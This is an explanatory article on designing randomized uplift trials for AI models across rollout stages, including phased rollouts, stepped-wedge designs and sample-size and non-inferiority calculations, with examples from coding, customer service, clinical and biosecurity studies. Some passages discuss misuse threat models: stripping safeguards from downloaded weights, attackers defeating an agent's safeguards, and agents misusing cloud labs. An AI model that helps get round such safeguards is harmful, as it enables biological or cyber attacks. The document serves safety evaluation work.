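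**Vetted partners.** This is the best stage for a long trial, because a developer can keep a model with its partners for as long as it likes. An eight-week laboratory trial could run while partners do useful work with the model. This is also the stage for trials with expert teams, but Righetti warns that they will be much harder than trials with novices. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define in new research, and dangerous research needs closer supervision. He wants researchers to start piloting them now.

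Developers may give partners an unrestricted model and the public a restricted one, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A trial should then test both. Suppose 12% of people succeed at a harmful task with only the internet, 14% with the restricted version and 32% with the unrestricted one. The unrestricted model adds 20 percentage points, and the safeguards remove 18 of them. The developer would learn that a public release is fairly safe only while the safeguards work, and that it should choose its partners carefully.

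**Limited public access.** The product is now close to its final form, so a trial can measure how much ordinary users benefit from it after accounting for any safeguards that get in their way. People on a waiting list can serve as the control arm, but the trial should be short because it delays their access. Trials involving harmful tasks still require a closed setting. If results are late, the developer can keep the number of users steady until they arrive.

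**General availability.** Trials after a full release can capture changes that earlier trials could not. Righetti points out that participants may be slow to learn to use a model well, and other companies may take months to build tools that make it more useful. Repeating the trial with new recruits would show whether the effect has grown. But a control group is harder to maintain once anyone can use the product at home, so researchers may have to supervise sessions or pay people not to use the product.

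**Downloadable weights.** The trial before a weight release has to be more demanding than the others, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards and train it further. Participants should therefore have a version that specialists have already adapted in this way. A developer can gain time by hosting the model for several months and publishing the weights only after the long trials are complete.

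Even a good trial may underestimate the eventual effect, because people will keep the weights while their skills and tools improve. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they will use it in a few years. A trial measures only how well people use it now, so the developer should publish the weights only if the result leaves a wide margin for later improvement.

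## How can a phased rollout serve as the experiment?

A phased rollout can serve as an experiment if chance decides who gets the product first. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that companies release in phases anyway, and considered such rollouts an underused source of evidence. A rollout ordered by a shortage of servers or a fixed sequence of regions can also work, provided that the order is unrelated to users' ability or motivation.

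Most rollouts aren't designed to measure uplift. In *Experimentation in Generative AI*, Akinci and Chiu explain that Microsoft first releases a new AI feature to a small share of users to check that it works, and doesn't treat the result as the final decision on whether to ship it.

### Drawing lots for a waiting list

The simplest design takes four steps:

1. The developer lists everyone who is due to receive the product.
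2. A computer draws at random who gets it first.
3. For a fixed period, the developer measures the same outcome in both groups.
4. Everyone else gets access, which ends the comparison.

In early 2024, Alibaba used the phased rollout of an assistant for its customer-service staff as an experiment. The assistant, built on the company's Qwen models, suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company gave it to a random 2,895 of 5,940 staff who had been in the job for less than a year. The other 3,045 worked without it for four weeks.

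Access to the assistant cut the time staff needed to identify a problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Customers gave slightly higher ratings but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant gave staff no new powers to resolve complaints, so they did not resolve more of them.

The effect also differed among staff in a way the average didn't show. Access raised ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale for the fifth of staff with the lowest ratings before the trial, but lowered them by 0.28 points for the top fifth, and slightly more of the top fifth's customers had to return. These top performers seem to have spent more time in other chats while a customer waited. Alibaba launched the assistant for all its staff the day after the trial ended, which left no time to act on a finding like this.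 A developer that wants to use the results to decide on a wider launch has to leave time between the last measurement and that launch.

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, carried out a similar rollout in 2025. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. From 30 January to 18 April, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Randomising within each clinic kept differences between neighbourhoods from distorting the comparison.

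Doctors who did not know about the tool then reviewed the records of 5,666 visits. They found that clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. But the reviewers saw only written records, and the tool also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so better record-keeping may explain part of the gain. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

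A later randomised trial of the same tool, with more than 9,600 patients, had similar results. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that clinicians made better decisions, but short-term patient outcomes did not change significantly.

Penda also ran AI Consult for the control group, but recorded its warnings without showing them to clinicians. After a month, clinicians who saw the most serious warnings left them unresolved only slightly less often than colleagues who never saw them. Penda responded with coaching and individual feedback, and clinicians began to act on more of the warnings. Without the hidden recordings, Penda might have concluded that the tool itself was of little use. The published result reflects both the tool and a good deal of coaching, so a clinic that only installed the software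 might gain less.

Software companies also use hidden recording to limit a comparison to the people a feature could affect. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* gives the example of a weather forecast in Bing's search results. Most people in the test never searched for the weather, and their data obscured any effect. By recording who in the control group would have seen the forecast, Microsoft could compare just those people with the people who did see it. An AI developer could do the same for a feature that only some of its users need.

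### Bringing in whole organisations one at a time

Randomising access by individual does not work for every product, because colleagues share tips and finished work, and some companies insist that all their employees have the same software. In these cases, the developer can randomise by team or whole organisation instead. In a stepped-wedge trial, the groups receive the product one after another in random order until all of them have it. This suits a developer with few support staff, because it can train one group at a time.

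The analysis treats each measurement as a sum of four parts:

outcome = group effect + period effect + treatment effect + error

The group effect covers lasting differences between groups, such as one organisation having more experienced staff. The period effect covers changes that affect everyone, such as a busy season. The treatment effect applies only in periods when the group has the product, and the error is whatever remains.

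Suppose three organisations receive a coding assistant in random order, one a month from the second month. Their usual output is 100, 80 and 120 tasks a month. Output everywhere grows by two tasks a month regardless, and the assistant adds ten. Without any error, the records would look like this, with an asterisk where the organisation has the assistant:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
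|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation A | 100 | 112* | 114* | 116* |
| Organisation B | 80 | 82 | 94* | 96* |
| Organisation C | 120 | 122 | 124 | 136* |

Comparing changes across organisations gives the assistant's effect. From month 1 to month 2, organisation A gained 12 tasks while the two still waiting for the assistant gained two each, so the assistant added ten. Each organisation's average is 14 tasks higher after it gets the assistant than before, but that overstates the effect because part of the rise would have happened anyway. Comparing all the entries with an asterisk to all those without one gives a gain of only 6.7, which is too low because the most productive organisation happened to go last.

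The last step gives the weakest comparison because no organisation is still waiting for the assistant in month 4. C can only be compared with A and B, which already have the assistant and whose output may still be rising as people learn to use it. If learning added three extra tasks in A and B that month, C's gain of 12 would be compared with a gain of five, and the assistant would appear to add only seven. Keeping one group waiting until the measurements are complete avoids this problem.

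Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed a phased rollout at an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Over about six weeks in autumn 2023, the company invited 3,054 software developers, team by team in random order, to use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a person types. The estimated effect of using Copilot was a 54% increase in completed tasks, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −30% to 138%. The interval is wide partly because programmers' output varies a great deal from week to week, and no team had the tool for more than about six weeks before the last one got it.

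The same paper covers two experiments closer to the waiting-list design. Microsoft withheld Copilot from about half of 1,746 developers for up to eight months, and Accenture withheld it from about 39% of 320 developers for five months. Combining these with the staggered rollout, Cui and colleagues estimate that using Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with an interval from about 6% to 46%. They weighted each result by its precision, so the staggered rollout counts for only about 6% of the combined estimate, although it involved more people than the other two experiments together. Anyone planning a stepped-wedge trial should therefore consider the time between steps at least as carefully as the number of users.

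This design suits vetted access. When Anthropic extended Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations, for example, it could have admitted them in three groups of 50, in random order, and compared how quickly the groups fixed serious flaws in their software. The last group would have waited longest for help, and a developer may reasonably refuse to choose at random whether a hospital or a games studio gets access first. It could still randomise the order among organisations with equally urgent needs.

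### When managers choose who goes first

Many companies complete a rollout before anyone thinks of studying it. Researchers can then use difference-in-differences, which takes the change among people who got the product and subtracts the change over the same period among people who did not. This subtraction gave the right answer for organisation A.

Randomizing the order of a rollout makes that comparison fair. If the order isn't random, the comparison depends on the parallel trends assumption, which is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the product. The groups can start at different levels, but if managers give the product first to people who are improving quickly, the estimated effect will include progress that would have happened anyway.

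The best-known study of an AI rollout, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024), used this method. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies for customer-support staff at a large American software company. Most of the rollout happened between autumn 2020 and early 2021, and the data cover 5,172 staff. Two trainers ran small online sessions around their other duties, and the budget capped the number of users. These limits determined the pace of the rollout, but managers decided who attended each session.

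Staff who received the assistant solved 2.5 problems an hour afterwards, 47% more than the 1.7 solved by staff who never had it. Much of that gap existed before the rollout, when the first group already solved 2.0 an hour. Adjusting for date and location alone gives an estimated effect of 23.9%. The estimate falls to 15.2% when the analysis also compares each person with their own earlier record and accounts for growing experience.

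The 15% figure is credible, though less secure than a randomised result. Output jumped in the first month of access and stayed high, which is hard to explain by a gradual trend. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also got similar results with newer statistical methods that allow the effect to differ between early and late groups. But the estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55 problems an hour when, to reduce the influence of managers' choices, they replaced each person's own start date with the date the assistant first reached that person's company, office and team.

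The company ran a small randomised pilot with about 50 staff in August 2020. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not use it properly because they did not know which staff were in the control group, information that would have taken almost no effort to record.

The Copilot experiments show how much the two methods' results can differ. Cui and colleagues analysed the same data once using the random assignment and once using difference-in-differences, which compared developers who had taken up Copilot with those who had not.

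| Company | Effect on completed tasks, difference-in-differences | Effect on completed tasks, random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 7.6% | 27.4% |
| Accenture | 52.7% | 17.9% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 1.7% | 54.0% |
| Combined | 6.2% | 26.1% |

Difference-in-differences gave a much lower figure at two companies and a much higher one at the third, so no simple correction would reconcile the two methods. Some of the gap may be chance, since the combined randomised estimate has a wide interval that just includes 6.2%. The methods also cover slightly different groups, because difference-in-differences includes everyone who took up Copilot, while the randomised estimate applies only to those who took it up because of the experiment. Difference-in-differences looked far more precise, with a combined interval from about 3% to 10%. That should worry a developer, because the interval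 reflects only chance variation and not the risk that people who chose to use Copilot were already on a different trend.

### Encouraging people who already have access

Once a product is available to everyone, its developer can no longer withhold it but can still encourage a random group to use it. For example, the developer might invite a random half of its customers to a free training session. Any later difference in output between the two halves comes from the invitation.

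Suppose the offer raises use from 40% to 80%, and the average output of the invited group is 6% higher. Only 40% of people changed their behaviour, so the whole gain must have come from them:

effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ change in use = 6% ÷ 0.4 = 15%

This is the same division that turned the effect of access into the effect of use in the invented trial of break-ins, except that here some people in the control group also use the product. In Alibaba's trial, staff with access used the assistant's suggestions at an average rate of 28.7%, and nobody else could use them. Dividing the 7.9% reduction in time by 0.287 gives about 27.5%, close to the 27.6% from Ni and colleagues' fuller analysis.

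The calculation is valid only if the offer is assigned at random, makes a real difference to use, and doesn't put anyone off the product. The offer must also affect output only through use, which is the hardest condition to meet. At Accenture, the developers with access also received training, and their managers encouraged them to use Copilot. If the extra attention made people work harder, the estimate would wrongly include that gain in Copilot's effect, and the division would magnify the error. Ni and colleagues tested for this by looking at staff who had access to the assistant but never used it. These workers' results did not change significantly, which suggests that access alone had no effect.

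The division also magnifies uncertainty. If the 6% in the example could be wrong by four percentage points either way, the 15% could be wrong by ten. The uncertainty is greater when the offer persuades fewer people to use the product, and a single email may persuade very few. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers who were offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders about five months later brought the share to 42.5%, but the experiment ended soon afterwards.

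The 15% also applies only to people whom the offer persuaded. In the example, 40% of people would have used the product anyway and 20% did not use it even when invited, and the experiment gives no estimate for either group. The persuadable people are the right ones to study when a company is deciding whether to pay for training, but not when the concern is misuse, because a determined attacker would use the product without being invited.

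### The products in these experiments are old

The field experiments tested products that are much less capable than those of late 2026:

| Study | Product | Period of the experiment or rollout | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Assistant built on GPT-3 | Mostly autumn 2020 to early 2021 | Phased, managers chose | 15% more problems solved per hour |
| Cui and colleagues | GitHub Copilot, 2022 and 2023 versions | September 2022 to December 2023 | Random access at two companies, random order at a third | 26% more completed tasks among people who used it because of the experiment |
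| Ni and colleagues | Assistant built on Qwen | January to February 2024 | Random half, four weeks | 7.9% less time to identify a problem |
| Korom and colleagues | AI Consult, using GPT-4o | January to April 2025 | Random half of clinicians in each clinic | 16% fewer diagnostic errors |

In all four cases, the AI made suggestions and a person decided what to do with them. AI agents, which carry out whole tasks, may have quite different effects. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that the productivity studies it reviewed all examined tools for completing code or holding a conversation. The paper itself traces the use of an agent, Claude Code, through public records of programmers' work, but those programmers chose whether to use it. A developer launching an agent in phases could therefore fill a large gap in the evidence by randomising the order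 in which users get access.

Publication accounts for part of the delay. A company running its own experiment can see the results as soon as it has analysed them, while outsiders may wait years. The older studies are still a useful guide to method. In both customer-service studies, the least skilled staff gained most and the quality of the best performers' work declined. That pattern may well persist after the products studied have been replaced, so a developer running a rollout today should plan to look for it.

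### What a rollout leaves out

Rollouts measure how ordinary people use a product for ordinary purposes, so they are a poor way to detect rare misuse. Suppose one user in 100,000 would use a new model to attack a network. A rollout to 20,000 people would have only about a one in five chance of including such a person, and the developer would probably never learn whether the attack succeeded. It would know even less about attackers on the waiting list, who don't appear in its logs. Paskov and colleagues note that policy decisions often depend on rare or hostile behaviour. An average gain in productivity provides almost no evidence about such behaviour, so measuring harmful uplift still requires closed trials.

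Giving people access in random order makes the comparison fair only among the people on the list. A company's own staff and first customers are often more skilled or more enthusiastic than those who come later. Microsoft therefore treats tests on its own staff as a step toward testing with general users, and warns against assuming the results will carry over exactly.

Business decisions can also cut an experiment short. A second experiment at Accenture ended when the company laid off 42% of the participants. Microsoft ended its experiment early, in April 2023, because developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted Copilot too. ChatGPT had come out a few months into the experiment, so by then developers without Copilot could use it for help with code.

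Rival products have since become much easier to find, and this kind of contamination shrinks the measured effect. If a product raises output by 10%, but 30% of the people on the waiting list use an equally good rival, the rollout will show a gain of only about 7%. The lower figure measures what the product adds to what is already on the market, not what AI as a whole adds to people's abilities.

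## Why might a result from one stage not hold at the next?

An uplift study estimates the effect of one product on one group of people, compared with one alternative. All three can change before the next stage of a rollout. Some changes make the earlier estimate too low and others make it too high, so a developer can't allow for them with a single margin of error.

### The product changes

Besides the model, an AI product includes hidden instructions (the system prompt), safety filters and tools such as web search. Paskov and colleagues report that companies often change these without telling researchers, and that the changes can materially affect a study's outcome. If a developer tests a model in March and releases it in May with web search and a stricter filter, search may raise the success rate at a harmful task while the filter lowers it. The success rate measured in March may therefore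 be too low or too high for the released product.

Changing the product during a study does the most damage when only some participants get the change, because people in the same arm are then using different products. A fixed snapshot prevents this, but the developer keeps working on the product, so the release version may differ from the one tested. Before relying on the result, the developer should run both versions on the same automated tasks. If the scores differ much, the developer can repeat part of the trial with new participants.

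Differences between generations of models are larger. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models by repeating each original test on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026 and fitting a trend to the results. It counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

By that measure, 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger. In 2023, for example, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist, but recent models given the same prompts rarely invented any. Most of the expired findings were failures of ability like this one, whereas those that lasted mostly concerned models' preferences and judgements.

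Queen and Zou tested models, not people using them, so their percentages don't apply directly to uplift studies. But the pattern suggests that a finding of no uplift goes out of date faster than a finding of large uplift. If a trial finds no effect because the model gave bad advice, the next model may well give better advice. A large effect is less likely to disappear, unless the developer adds safeguards that remove it.

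### Wrong advice in the laboratory trial

Active Site's laboratory trial of novices, which found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models, seems to have aged in this way. Researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND re-examined its records in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They reconstructed what participants did and when, read their conversations with the models, and checked their laboratory notebooks.

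The researchers looked closely at a step that needs no manual skill. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. Anyone who compared the sequences carefully could work out the answer, so the researchers expected models with enough context to give correct advice. They could also check each participant's choice against the known answer.

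The original analysis counted people as correct if the right pieces were among the materials they requested, but many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues instead scored each person on what they used in their last attempt.

| People in the AI arm | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the arm | 77 | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
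| Chose the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Could have succeeded at the bench | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Four of the 33 people with the right pieces used the wrong method, which leaves 29. Twelve people succeeded at the bench, which is 21% of the 56 in the original count but 41% of the 29 in the recount. Manual work was still difficult, but just over half of the people who requested materials (31 of 60) chose the wrong pieces or method before their manual skill could matter.

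The conversations help explain why. Mid-2025 models frequently gave wrong advice and coped much less well than 2026 models with badly written questions. Handling such questions well is especially important for novices, who may not know which details to include. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2026 models gave more accurate advice and no longer made several of the consequential mistakes.

If all 60 people had used the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI arm (32%) would have assembled the DNA. In the study, 16% of the AI arm and 18% of the internet-only arm did so. This rough estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right pieces may have been more careful in the laboratory. The recount covers only the AI arm, so it doesn't show how many people in the internet-only arm made the same mistakes.

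*November 2026 links* (Turner, 2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that the 2025 models "did not provide the same level of help" as a current model could have. A developer releasing a model in late 2026 should therefore not cite Active Site's result as evidence that its model provides little uplift. The trial is still useful for finding the steps where novices fail and for estimating how many participants a new trial would need.

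Researchers can't tell from better advice alone how many more people would succeed. Someone who receives a better first answer will ask a different second question, so researchers can't test a new model just by replaying an old conversation. Some participants may also ignore correct advice. Nobody has yet tested the newer models' advice in the laboratory under the same conditions.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the remaining barrier is lower than many people assume. They estimate that pipetting and sterile work take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. They put learning to carry out a whole protocol at weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes at years.

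These estimates come from the scientists' own experience, and Active Site's results only partly support them. About four in five participants passed the pipetting task, but fewer than one in five produced the virus within eight weeks. The trial alone can't show which failures were manual and which came from bad advice.

Repeating only the DNA task would be a sensible first step. Researchers could give one group a 2026 model, another a mid-2025 model if its developer still offers it, and a third only the internet. Detecting a rise from 18% to 32% with 80% power would take about 150 people per group, roughly twice as many as Active Site had in each group. That is a large trial for a single task, but it would measure how better advice changes what people can do.

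### The comparison changes

A control arm can become unrealistic even if the product stays the same. Search engines and office software now include AI, so a control group working without any AI may no longer resemble ordinary people who don't have the new product.

In the invented trial of break-ins to a practice network, 20% of people succeeded with the model and 12% with internet search. Suppose that a year later the search engine answers questions with AI, and 17% of people succeed with search alone. The model now adds only three percentage points over search, though AI as a whole still adds eight over search without AI. The old estimate can therefore overstate what the next release will add, but a new trial that compares the model with AI search can underestimate how much AI has added in total.

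The best remedy is to keep one control condition the same in every round of trials and update another to match the tools people currently use. Researchers should also specify those tools exactly, including whether the search engine's AI answers were on. The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested agreeing on standard sets of tools for common settings, such as academic research, which would make results easier to compare.

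**Secret use of AI.** People in the control arm may use AI despite being told not to, and this contamination usually makes the measured effect too small. One expert expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where patients in the control arm probably can't get the drug. Cheating also becomes more tempting as a rollout proceeds, because by general availability anyone can get the product on their phone.

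Removing known cheaters from the analysis can also make the control arm look more capable than it is, if the people who struggle most are the most likely to cheat. It is safer to keep everyone in their assigned arm and estimate how much AI each arm used. If 90% of the treatment arm and 20% of the control arm used comparable AI, and the treatment arm's success rate was seven percentage points higher, the effect of use would be 7 ÷ (0.9 − 0.2) = 10 points.

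That calculation needs accurate figures on rule-breaking. Paskov and colleagues report one way to get them, an amnesty after the study in which participants can admit breaking the rules without penalty. Restricted laptops and supervised sessions reduce cheating, but they make the study less like ordinary work.

Participants with AI access can affect the control arm without breaking any rules, for example by passing on a method they learned from the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends randomising whole groups of people who influence each other, such as teams.

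### Developers who would not work without AI

METR's research on programmers shows how a control arm can become unrepresentative because people don't want to be in it. In its first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks, some with AI and some without, in random order. METR (2026) reports a 20% slowdown with AI, with a confidence interval from about 2% to 40% slower.

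The developers had expected AI to make them faster, as Fortune reported, and they still believed afterwards that it had. A survey of them would therefore have shown the opposite of what was measured.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. Many more developers than in the first trial declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks they were unwilling to do without AI. METR concluded that the trial gave an unreliable signal and probably underestimated the benefit of AI.

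Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time needed for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. Across all ten, AI saves 25% of the time. If the developer withholds three of the tasks on which AI helps from the study, only two of the remaining seven benefit, and the measured saving falls to 14%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks included in the study.

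Some commentators presented the second trial as proof of an 18% gain in productivity, but according to *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), METR itself considered the data too compromised to support that finding. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase (quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

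Neither trial therefore gives a usable estimate for the tools of late 2026. The slowdown was a credible result for a small group of experts using early 2025 tools on software they knew well. Applying it to new agents would be a mistake, as would assuming that the second trial measured how much things had improved.

Developers planning a rollout should compare working with the product to working without AI early, before people depend on it. Researchers can also choose the tasks themselves, or have participants commit to a full list of tasks before learning that they must do some without AI. Researchers should record who declines to take part and why, so that they don't mistake a change in who participates for a change in the product.

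Once people refuse to work without AI, comparing the new version with the previous one is more practical, because few people will object to using the older version for a few weeks. This comparison measures only what the new version adds, which is often what the developer needs to know for the next release decision.

Time per task may also become a poor measure, because a programmer who has several agents working at once can't easily say how many minutes any one task took. Counting the acceptable work finished over a week would avoid that problem, but it would take longer and require careful grading.

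### The users change

People get better at using AI, so an estimate from the first weeks after a release may be too low a year later. An expert from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might gain little at first but succeed after six months of learning about the technology.

An early RAND study of biological attack planning suggests how much this can matter. According to Walsh (2024), the researchers saw teams struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features, so partway through they added a team with considerable experience of language models. Its average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams.

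This was one team that joined late, and its members were also skilled at reading academic papers about the models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of practice with AI. RAND's researchers concluded that a team's make-up seemed to matter more than whether it had access to a model. A study that tests only beginners could therefore miss much of the later risk.

A developer can test both ordinary users and people who have had thorough training. The gap between the two groups' results gives a rough estimate of how much the effect might rise as users gain skill. The estimate is rough because nobody yet knows the best ways to use a new model, and METR lists teaching novices to get the most from one as an open problem. The gap may also shrink as models get better at understanding poor questions.

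The average effect can change from one stage to the next because the mix of users changes, even if no individual becomes more skilled. Suppose a model raises the success rate by 20 percentage points among specialists and by 4 among everyone else. If specialists make up 80% of the staff at vetted partners, the average effect there is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 4 = 16.8 points. If they make up 10% of public users, the average effect among the public is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 points.

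In principle, a developer can make this adjustment before the public release if it has an estimate for each group and a good idea of who will join next. The adjustment fails if the early users also differ in ways that nobody measured, such as enthusiasm. A better approach is to recruit some people who resemble the next stage's users for the current trial. *Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers to state which people, tasks, setting and AI system a result covers, and to treat it as evidence about that combination only.

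The lower average would not be reassuring about misuse, because specialists still gain 20 points and many more of them may now have access.

**Expectations.** Participants know whether they have a chatbot, and those given a much-praised new model may trust it too much or try harder than they otherwise would. By general release, the excitement may have faded, and part of the effect may have disappeared as a result.

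Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers must decide whether to treat expectations as a distortion or as part of how people really use AI. A company buying an assistant may want to include the effect of its staff's enthusiasm, if it lasts. A developer estimating how much its model can contribute to an attack will want to separate that contribution from the effect of expectations.

Researchers can't hide whether a participant has AI, but they can often hide which model the participant has. If everyone uses the same interface without knowing which model is behind it, expectations should be similar in both groups. Researchers can also ask participants for predictions before assigning them to groups, and then rely on measured performance rather than participants' impressions. Measurement matters because developers in METR's first trial still believed that AI had sped them up after it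 had slowed them down.

### When the AI does most of the work

Most uplift studies are designed for tasks that a person does with AI's help. With an agent, the person may only set the goal and wait. The participant's skill then matters less, and the trial can be a poor guide to the risk.

In the written biology trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices using models often scored lower than the best models did alone, because the novices made mistakes. Such mistakes offer little lasting protection, since people can learn to give the model the whole task and accept its answer.

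Suppose an agent working alone breaks into the invented practice network in 70% of its runs, while 20% of the people with the model succeeded in the trial. Attackers would then be likely to run the agent alone instead of using the model as the trial participants did. Anyone who could start the agent and get past its safeguards might have close to a 70% chance of breaking in. A developer that reported only the eight-point uplift would badly understate the danger.

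In one real case, Aguirre and colleagues tested people on RAND's practice cyberattacks. Few completed the harder ones, but an agent later completed them all.

Agents may also reduce the need for specialist knowledge in biology. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents could begin to use specialised biological software without an expert. They recommend further tests of what agents can design with it. Beginning to use a tool is much easier than producing something dangerous with it, so the finding is an early warning, not a measure of harmful uplift.

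Some developers withhold details of their biological AI tools, partly to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test, built with SecureBio, of whether agents can recreate these tools from limited public information. If they can, a person without vetted access might still get a working copy. A trial that assumed the control arm could not have the tool would then use the wrong comparison.

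Testing the AI alone can also mislead. Specialists may have set up the agent and its tools, and a practice network may have no defenders. In the trial of penetration testers, an agent working alone did not break into any of the network's internal machines. Laboratory work also requires somebody to handle the materials, although the SecureBio and RAND researchers mention the possibility that agents could misuse contract laboratories or "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers.

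A study that tests the agent alone and people working with it in their usual way could add a group given brief instructions to delegate as much as possible to it. If the agent does best alone, the developer should base its estimate of the danger on that result, and use the human groups to find out how many people can get the agent running, defeat its safeguards and notice when it has failed.

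## What results should widen, hold or narrow access?

A developer should widen access when a trial has ruled out a harmful amount of uplift, which is a stronger finding than "no significant uplift". Deciding how much uplift is harmful is a value judgement, so somebody has to set the limit before the results arrive.

### What "no significant uplift" leaves open

In Active Site's laboratory trial, 4 of 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without it. The p-value of 0.759 doesn't mean there is a 76% chance that AI has no effect.

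The confidence intervals are more informative:

| Measure | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | AI tripling the success rate | AI doubling it |
| Risk difference | −1.4 points | About −9 to +6 points | The 15-point gain that forecasters expected | A gain of 5 points |

The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate, is √(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76), or 3.8 percentage points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of −1.4, from −8.8 to +6.1. This formula is rough when successes are this rare, and a method better suited to small counts gives the −9.9 to 6.9 quoted earlier.

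The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* is good evidence against a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. The paper estimates that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A gain of 6 percentage points would nearly double a success rate of 6.6%. The paper also warns against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

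### How many people a trial needs

Researchers can calculate in advance how many people they need. If *a* is the success rate without AI, *b* is the rate with AI that they want to be able to detect, and *m* is the average of the two, the number of people per arm is:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (b − a)²

The 1.96 sets a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.842 sets 80% power. For a rise from 5% to 20%, the average is 12.5%. The two terms in the brackets are 0.917 and 0.384, which add up to 1.30. Squaring that and dividing by 0.15² gives 75.1, so each arm needs 76 people.

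| Rise to detect | People per arm |
|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 76 |
| 5% to 15% | 141 |
| 5% to 10% | 435 |
| 5% to 7% | 2,213 |

A trial the size of Active Site's could therefore detect a 15-point rise fairly reliably. METR gives a rise of that size as an example of a future result that would matter for policy. Detecting a 5-point rise would take 870 participants in total and cost nearly $11 million, based on Active Site's cost of about $12,400 per participant.

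The accuracy of the sample-size calculation depends on the estimated success rate without AI. Researchers often take this estimate from a pilot, but small pilots are imprecise. If 2 of 20 people succeed in a pilot, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 30%. Detecting a 15-point rise requires 65 people per arm at the lower rate and 163 at the higher one.

### Ruling out a harmful effect

An ordinary significance test assumes that AI has no effect and checks whether the data contradict this. A small or careless trial rarely provides enough evidence to reject that assumption, so its results tend to be reassuring. A non-inferiority test instead assumes that uplift is at least as large as a chosen limit, and the developer has to show that it is smaller.

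The test has three steps:

1. Before the trial, choose the largest uplift that would count as harmless.
2. After the trial, calculate a 90% confidence interval for the risk difference.
3. Conclude that uplift is below the limit only if the whole interval is below it.

The interval is 90% because only its upper end matters here, and the true effect exceeds it about 5% of the time. For Active Site's trial, the upper end is about 5.4 points, so the trial would have passed with a limit of 6 points but not 5.

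(An equivalence test also checks that AI doesn't reduce success by more than the limit. That is useful for a medical assistant, but a developer worried about attacks has no reason to mind if AI makes attackers worse.)

These approximate sample sizes assume that 5% of people succeed without AI, and give an 80% chance of passing:

| Largest harmless uplift | People per arm if AI adds nothing | People per arm if AI adds 2 points |
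|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 60 | 110 |
| 5 points | 235 | 770 |
| 2 points | 1,470 | No number is enough |

Proving that a model is nearly harmless therefore takes a large trial, especially if the model helps a little. For the gravest risks, where even 2 points of uplift might be too much, a trial of realistic size can't provide that proof, so a developer would have to rely more on safeguards and other evidence.

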